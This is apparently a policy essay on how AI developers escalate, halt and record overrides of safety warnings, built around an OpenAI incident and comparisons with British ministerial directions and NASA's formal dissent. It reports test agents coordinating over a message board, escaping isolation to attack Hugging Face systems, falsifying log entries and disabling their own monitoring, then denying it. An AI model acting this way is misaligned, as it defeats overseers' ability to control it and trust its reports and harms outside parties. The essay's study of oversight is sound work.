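| July 7 | The leaders handling the incident did not appreciate the message board or what it meant | Tests resumed |
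| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The June 27 advice looks terrible now, but it was easier to defend at the time. The test was meant to see whether models could find and exploit security flaws, so an alert about suspicious network activity might have looked like the test working. The message board should have changed the advice, because these agents were supposed to work alone. Responders had noticed the board and let the run continue.

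A short stop would have caused little disruption. OpenAI later halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of the incident. Even if stopping the June test for a day had been as disruptive as one day of that halt, which is surely an overestimate, a one-in-14 chance of preventing the halt would have justified it, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

The July 7 restart was the worst of the three decisions, because by then OpenAI had opened an incident and knew that agents had seized control of part of its infrastructure. Its engineers repaired that part without answering, and perhaps without asking, why agents meant to be isolated were cooperating. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI admits that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. That view would also explain the July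 7 restart, since a security team that finds a hole closes it. The agents looked for another hole and were back on the public internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" on July 7 but does not identify who gave it. Nobody has said publicly whether that person knew what the May team or the June responders had seen.

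### Who knew, and when

OpenAI has not published when its executives first learned that agents were escaping their test environments. Its technical report states that teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the company understood the scope of the activity, which places those reports around July 20. Someone may have told an executive earlier, on July 5 or in May.

Executives had apparently heard a more general warning well before then. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times story based on internal messages the newspaper saw. Two employees, whom the story does not name, had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time, and the employees said no extra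 security followed. OpenAI has since confirmed the gap they complained about. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on the July tests.

A company spokesperson mentioned the Safety and Security Committee's oversight of the review in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published on July 24, so the committee knew within three days of the public announcement. It is still unknown whether the committee knew earlier or had a part in the July 7 restart.

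The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI when and how it first learned of the incident. OpenAI replied on August 31, largely by pointing to what it had already published, and Casar's office called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew about the agents' behavior, and complained that its report left out important details.

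The outside investigation can't settle the matter. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They learned a lot about the agents, including that about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation, its safeguards and its planned fixes. Nearly everything outsiders know about the human decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Its account is unflattering, which is some comfort, since a company trying to hide the June 27 advice probably wouldn't have published it.

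### The pause in August

OpenAI eventually showed that it could stop training. Right after the incident, it halted models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually resumed the work. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones.

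OpenAI gave two reasons for the two-week halt, the incident and its worries about Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The dates suggest that the incident was the earlier cause. OpenAI wrote about the halt in the past tense on August 18, and if the halt was over by then, it had begun by August 4, before the conclusion about Astra. Early test results may already have alarmed people, however.

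OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt only when a model reaches Critical. If the pause began before anyone had concluded that a model had reached that level, it was voluntary, and OpenAI could end it at any time. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who ordered the pause. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate would normally decide, but the head of research could have ordered it, or the committee could have insisted on it.

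On August 26, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The largest run was still on hold that day. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted it two days later without updating the Preparedness Framework. The technical report had described the new rules as work in progress, so they probably weren't finished either.

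OpenAI had first put risky work in more isolated environments, cut back internet access and made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Those measures probably protect people more than a document does. But they don't solve the July 7 problem, because someone approved a restart on August 28 by a standard that outsiders can't see, and may also have set that standard.

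### An escalation path

OpenAI's plan has most of the right parts. It provides for triggers based on severity, names the kinds of teams that must respond, and promises to settle who can pause work, isolate systems, warn outsiders and approve a restart. What it has published doesn't yet attach those powers to particular people. A developer could fill in the blanks like this:

1. Anyone working with a model, including an outside reviewer, may pause a run at once without asking. Monitoring software may do so too.
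2. The pause alerts on-call staff from safety, security and research. The run resumes only if they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If they can't, or if nobody answers, it stays stopped.
3. Within four hours, the on-call staff tell the heads of safety and security, who check whether anyone has reported similar behavior before.
4. Within 24 hours, the head of safety tells the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee directly if a model has left its test environment, taken control of a company system or affected anyone outside. The company warns those outsiders the same day.
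5. The heads of safety and security must both approve a restart, in writing, after explaining what the model did and why it should not happen again. The board committee must also agree if the incident reached the fourth step. Silence from any of them means no.

The time limits are a judgement, and a developer might reasonably choose others. What each person has to prove matters more. On June 27 the on-call staff considered whether stopping was required. Under these rules they would have had to show that the alarm was false, which they couldn't have done while agents were using an unauthorized channel. On July 7, two people would have had to explain the message board before signing.

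The second step is also stricter than OpenAI's present rule. In August the company described a system that aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting serious trouble. Staff then have another 30 minutes to clear the alert before they are expected to pause the work, which allows up to an hour in total. An hour would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took just under 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to broad control of several groups of machines, but it may be too long for a faster model. OpenAI was still building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responded, so eWeek's account of an automatic halt goes further than what the company said at the time.

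False alarms would cause little delay to a single run. If monitors raised ten a week and each took the full half hour to clear, the run would lose five of the week's 168 hours, or about 3%. They would be harder on the staff. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* points out that one employee might have to handle alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents, and would see only summaries of what they had done. A developer with that many alerts would have to reserve the automatic stop for serious ones, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, and hire more people to handle the rest.

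Stopping also requires knowing where the model is. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another copy running on July 29. OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt tests by type across the company. Until a developer has such a tool and an accurate list of its models, it can't be sure that a stop will take effect, even if the chief executive orders it.

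Employees must also believe that they can use the first step safely. In October, three former OpenAI safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal. OpenAI defended the dismissals in a memo and a public statement (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI may have had good grounds, but an engineer deciding whether to halt an expensive run will still remember the dismissals. The company should therefore have to show an independent director its reasons before it dismisses anyone who has recently used the power.

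### Evidence from the system under review

Every step after the first depends on somebody finding out what the model did, and people can no longer do that by reading the records themselves. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each record and 65 working years for all of them.

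The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that the AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analyst's summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR saw no specific instance of lying, but it could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

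Some of the underlying records were also unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of them, all as small and fairly obvious experiments. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, the day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter the board's contents, though METR thought it unlikely that they had altered them.

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that the method "would fail catastrophically" against models that really were conspiring. That seems right, and more time would not have resolved the problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also warns that models could manipulate safety evidence. A head of safety who approves a restart based on an AI-written summary may be relying on a model closely related to the one being restarted.

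Using another developer's model would help, because it is less likely to share the same faults or sympathies. METR doesn't explain why it used OpenAI's, and commenters wondered whether it had a choice. Investigators could have a second model recheck a random tenth of the records, for perhaps $40,000 at the same rate, and read the passages where the two models disagree. They could also plant invented misconduct in the records to see how much the analyst finds. If it found all 60 planted cases, the investigators could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 cases of that kind. But a deceptive analyst might recognize the planted cases, report them all and omit the real ones. People still have to read some raw records, chosen at random and stored where no agent can change them.

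Monitoring has the same weakness. On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

A disabled monitor would raise no alarm, so the escalation path would fail without the on-call staff noticing. The monitor should therefore run on separate machines that the agents can't control and send a signal every few minutes to show that it is working, and the run should stop if that signal is lost.

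## Whether overrides should be recorded and published

Sharma wants developers to record who authorized any override, and why, before a release goes ahead. Otherwise a chief executive can go ahead with the release and explain the decision later. A signed half-page record would have shown who at OpenAI approved the July 7 restart of the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and what that person had read beforehand.

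Requiring an executive to write down his reasons before overriding a safety warning creates a record of what he knew and expected at the time. Nobody asks for an explanation after a launch that goes well. If he writes one after a launch goes badly, he already knows what went wrong, probably has a lawyer's help, and may honestly misremember how serious the warning looked. Writing the reasons in advance may also make him notice that he has no answer to the objection. He can still go ahead, so a safety team that always wants more tests can't use the rule to block a launch.

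The board needs to see the whole record before work proceeds, while it can still step in. A regulator or outside reviewer can wait a few days, but needs enough technical detail to judge the reasons and compare them with those of other developers. Some reviewers may also publish their views, within the limits of their contracts. The public needs less detail and can wait longer. Customers who read about a series of overrides can switch to another developer, and voters can ask for a law.

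A NASA rule strengthens the public's claim to be told about overrides. When a decision puts people's safety at risk, those people or their representative must formally agree to take the risk (NASA, 2023). An astronaut can agree, but the people a superintelligent system might harm can't. Telling them about the decision is a poor substitute for asking them, but currently they aren't told.

### Written orders from British ministers

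In each British government department, a senior official called the accounting officer answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires spending to meet four standards: regularity (the department has the legal power and the budget), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a minister wants something that fails one of them, the procedure is as follows:

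1. The official tells the minister and looks for a way to change the proposal.
2. If that fails and the minister insists, the official must ask for a written direction, naming the standard that the proposal doesn't meet. A minister who gives the order orally must promptly confirm it in writing.
3. The official carries out the order "without further ado".
4. The official promptly sends the papers to two parliamentary committees, the head of the National Audit Office and the Treasury.
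5. The official publishes the request and the direction, unless the public interest requires confidentiality. In that case the same recipients still get the papers, with an estimate of when the secrecy can end.

A direction can't make an unlawful act lawful. The official should also check whether the minister still supports it if circumstances change.

On February 16, 2026, Little (2026), the top official at the Cabinet Office, wrote to the prime minister about a severance payment for the departing Cabinet Secretary, Chris Wormald. The payment was more than his contract entitled him to, and she couldn't determine in the time available whether it was good value. Starmer (2026) directed her to pay it, and the Cabinet Office (2026) published both letters the same day. But Starmer's reply mostly repeats two considerations that Little had suggested to him, the public interest in settling the matter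 and the need to avoid distracting the government. A developer should require an executive who overrides an objection to answer it in his own words.

Ministers issued only 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, about three a year. According to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021), there were seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, and most of those in 2020 were for pandemic support to businesses. The official list, *Ministerial Directions*, has none from 2011 to 2014, although the presumption that the government will publish them dates from 2011.

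The numbers could be low because the procedure works. The Institute for Government (2021), a think tank, writes that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them of such problems. But officials may also be reluctant to request a direction. In 2016 the National Audit Office found several cases, including a failed reorganization of fire service control rooms, in which officials had serious doubts about value for money but did not request one. Nobody can count how often an official threatened to request a direction and the minister backed down. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1999), the prime minister said that the government kept no central record of formal dissents unless they led to a direction.

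British officials also have a personal reason to object. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a direction is "protection for them" when a parliamentary committee questions them about the spending. Nobody outside a developer routinely questions its head of safety about the launches she let through. If a company copied the letters without the questioning, its safety staff might rarely ask for one. The board's safety committee could supply some of that pressure by asking the head of safety every year to defend each approval.

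### NASA's dissenters

NASA's procedure grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. Foam had struck its wing at launch, and engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. According to NASA (2013), managers left emails unanswered, some emails did not make the request clear, arguments in person led to no action, and it was unclear which team was responsible for the question. A formal request might have forced an official answer. The accident's investigators concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much as any technical failure, and NASA acknowledged this in its plan to change that culture.

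At NASA today, an employee who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can raise a Formal Dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions and reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. The employee can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Anyone who overrules the dissent must explain why to the employee and to the managers above. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, add that NASA prohibits retribution, and that engineers and safety staff with authority independent of the project guide the dissenter and make sure the result is documented.

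The joint statement of facts would be useful at an AI developer. If the people who restarted OpenAI's tests on July 7 had needed to agree on a list of facts with the team that saw an agents' message board in May, the list would probably have included the message board.

NASA records a dissent only if the employee asks. Its older training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, told staff that preferring another option did not justify a dissent, which was "a big deal!" This warning discourages trivial complaints, but perhaps also the early, uncertain ones that matter most. No step in the process requires publication, so the record is mainly for managers.

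A written procedure also can't make people comfortable using it. In 2024, five thrusters on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Investigators later interviewed 66 people about the mission. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some described optimistic presentations that discouraged dissent, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt they had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. NASA eventually brought Starliner home without its crew, so the people urging caution had some influence. An override record could correct this by making the person who wants to proceed write the case for safety.

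### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

OpenAI has publicly described one decision that looks like an override. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts, behavior known as sycophancy. The results of the company's automated tests were mostly good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company weighed those doubts against the favorable results and decided to launch. The problem was clear by April 27, and OpenAI began restoring the old version the next day. On May 2 it said that launching had been "the wrong call".

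The testers' warning was vague. None had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. A rule that applied only to formal objections might not have covered their concerns. It would have been better to ask each tester before the launch whether they would go ahead with it.

OpenAI's account leaves out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, and whether any of them wanted to wait. A record from April 23 could have included this information. It would also have shown how worrying the doubts looked before anyone knew the outcome.

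Records of the earlier launches would have been more useful for judging OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If its testers had been uneasy about all of them and the others had turned out fine, launching this one was more reasonable than it now looks. If they had been uneasy only about this one, OpenAI had less excuse for launching it.

To its credit, OpenAI explained the mistake within a week and promised to block launches over such behavior even when the numbers looked good. But its users had already seen the problem. If OpenAI had made the same mistake with a model that only its researchers used, outsiders might never have heard about it.

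### What developers already have to disclose

Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate, document what it finds and update the board every quarter, even on reports it couldn't substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. It also promises not to retaliate, but that promise is company policy, while a federal rule protects nuclear workers from retaliation. Its employment agreements must not stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns.

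Anthropic's policy lets the chief executive and the officer decide against their own specialists' advice, so an override is usually not a breach. The specialists' written comments on a Risk Report go to the board and the trust along with the decision, so directors could learn of an objection, but only after the decision has been made. Nobody has to answer the objection. The public report must explain why the benefits justify the risks, but it doesn't have to identify who disagreed.

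California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person at the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee could therefore disclose some overrides safely, but the law would probably not protect a tester who only thought GPT-4o felt off.

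| Existing duty | What triggers it | Who hears | Does it cover an override that led to no incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | A possible breach of the policy | The board; the public if Anthropic chooses | Only if someone reports it as a breach |
| Anthropic's Risk Report procedure | Approval of a report | The board and the trust | Partly, through the internal comments |
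| SB 53's internal reports | An employee reports a danger or violation | Officers and directors | Only if an employee reports it |
| SB 53's incident reports | A critical safety incident | California's emergency services office | No |

None of these duties requires a developer to tell the public about an override that led to no incident. Even the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested became public only through court testimony. The public still doesn't know how often the company's executives have overruled their advisers. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose the committee's interventions, which wouldn't include an override that never reached the committee.

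A developer could make disclosure of its overrides legally enforceable without a new law. If it promised in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 to disclose every override, California could fine it for hiding one.

### A specimen record

If the chief executive in the earlier example decided to go ahead with the March 1 launch without the six extra weeks of tests, the record might look like this:

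| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Head of safety, February 20: hold the release until April 12 |
| Evidence | The model switched off its log in 4 of 50 tests, and nobody knows why. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Raw test results attached |
| Dissent | The head of safety has read the reasons below and still objects. One of her five testers disagrees with her and suspects a software bug |
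| Decision-maker | Chief executive, signed February 26 |
| Reasons | A second log, on machines the model can't reach, will record everything it does. I expect no tampering in the first month |
| Conditions | Release to 20 customers only. Engineers stop using the model unsupervised. Testing continues. We withdraw the model if it disables any log |
| Expiry date | March 29. Access ends unless I sign a new decision |
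| Later outcome | Board committee's analyst, April 12: the model disabled a customer's log on March 19. We withdrew it that day. Tests have since traced the fault to a training error |

The board's safety committee would receive the record of the override on February 26, three days before the launch. A regulator or outside reviewer might get it within a week. The public version could leave out how the model switched off its log.

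The reasons include a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, as it did in this case, whereas "the benefits outweigh the risks" would have fit any outcome. The expiry date makes the chief executive decide again when he knows more. Someone other than the chief executive should write the last entry, since he has an interest in how it reads. Directors should be careful about judging him by a single outcome, because a reckless launch can go well by luck.

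### How a record could backfire

A head of safety who knows that her objection will embarrass her boss may write "some uncertainty remains" when she means "wait". Some British officials worried that asking their minister for a direction would suggest that the relationship had broken down. A developer could reduce this pressure by requiring her to recommend proceeding or waiting before every launch, so that she could object on a routine form without having to start a confrontation. She might still give in and recommend proceeding, especially if the chief executive could dismiss her.

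She might instead recommend waiting every time, so that nobody could blame her for an accident. The small number of British directions suggests that this problem is manageable, though officials there lose goodwill when they object. A series of records would expose the habit. If she had recommended waiting before all 30 launches, the directors would know that they could learn nothing about any particular model from her advice.

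Extra arguments are another drawback. Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disputes that drag on, including those in which the threat of a Formal Dissent delays a decision. But they found that churn most often occurred when managers had accepted a risk and people kept arguing without filing a dissent that would force a resolution. A formal record might therefore save time.

Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, because a description of how a model got around its safeguards could help an attacker, and details of its training could help a rival. Neither risk justifies hiding that an override happened. When a member of Parliament asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*, replied that the government doesn't publish information about them. The public can't tell whether such directions are rare. Anthropic's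 rule for its Risk Reports is better, because the company must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. A developer could treat confidential overrides the same way.

Company lawyers would probably worry most about lawsuits. After an accident, a signed note showing that the chief executive knew about the disabled logs would be strong evidence for the victims. Lawyers might advise him to write as little as possible, or to send everything through them in the hope of keeping it privileged. But even without a note, the victims' lawyers could still obtain private emails and texts, as lawyers did in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A note with sensible conditions would help a careful executive defend himself and hurt a careless one, which seems fair. If the law required such notes from every large developer, no company would take on the legal risk alone.

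The hardest problem is that people can settle a disagreement before the record begins. The chief executive might ask the head of safety over lunch what she plans to recommend, and they might agree on "proceed with monitoring". The file would show no disagreement. Before any manager sees their findings and recommendations, the testers could enter them in a system that saves every version. The company's release software could also refuse to launch a model without a completed record. These measures would make private deals harder, because more people would have to join in, but would not prevent them.

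### Later publication and bare counts

Delaying publication for 90 days would protect many commercial secrets until they mattered less. The public would read about the March 1 launch on May 30, too late to avoid the model's first months but perhaps in time for the next launch. In Britain, even a short delay has drawn criticism. On June 29, 2015, ministers ordered a grant to the charity Kids Company over an official's objection. The government published this direction on July 16, and the charity closed in August. The Institute for Government argued that routinely publishing directions promptly would strengthen accountability. Ninety days could be far too long for a system that might improve itself within weeks, so delaying publication would be acceptable only if the board and a regulator had already seen the record.

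Publishing only the number of overrides would protect more secrets but could mislead. If one developer's advisers recommended waiting before five of 20 launches and its executives overruled them once, it would report one override. A second developer whose advisers never objected would report none and look safer. British figures on ministerial overrides are just as hard to interpret. In Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* from November 2024, the Treasury said it had published no directions since July 6. That could mean ministers had followed officials' advice, officials hadn't objected, or any directions were confidential.

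A useful count would include the number of decisions, the number of recommendations to wait, and how many of those recommendations the advisers withdrew, how many the executives accepted, and how many they overruled. At a company that launches only a few models a year, the count would hide less than it appears to, because people could often guess which model each number referred to.

### Measuring the effect

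Northern Ireland's Department of Finance decided to publish ministerial directions from April 1, 2021, and has a list going back to 2007. A researcher could compare how often and how bluntly officials objected before and after the change. The results would be hard to interpret because some information was already public, the pandemic alone led to 51 directions, and Northern Ireland had no ministers for almost three years before 2020.

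AI developers could better test how publication affects advice by running an experiment on routine updates, where a mistake would do little harm. They would choose at random which records to publish and tell advisers the choice before the advisers wrote their recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which records would be published could then grade how clear and critical the advice was. Testers could also privately give an outside reviewer their estimate of the chance of serious trouble. If these estimates stayed the same but the published advice became milder, publication would be softening the advice.

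If advisers normally recommended waiting 20% of the time, such a test would need about 200 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. A developer making 40 suitable decisions a year would take ten years to collect all 400, but five such developers pooling their decisions could do it in two.
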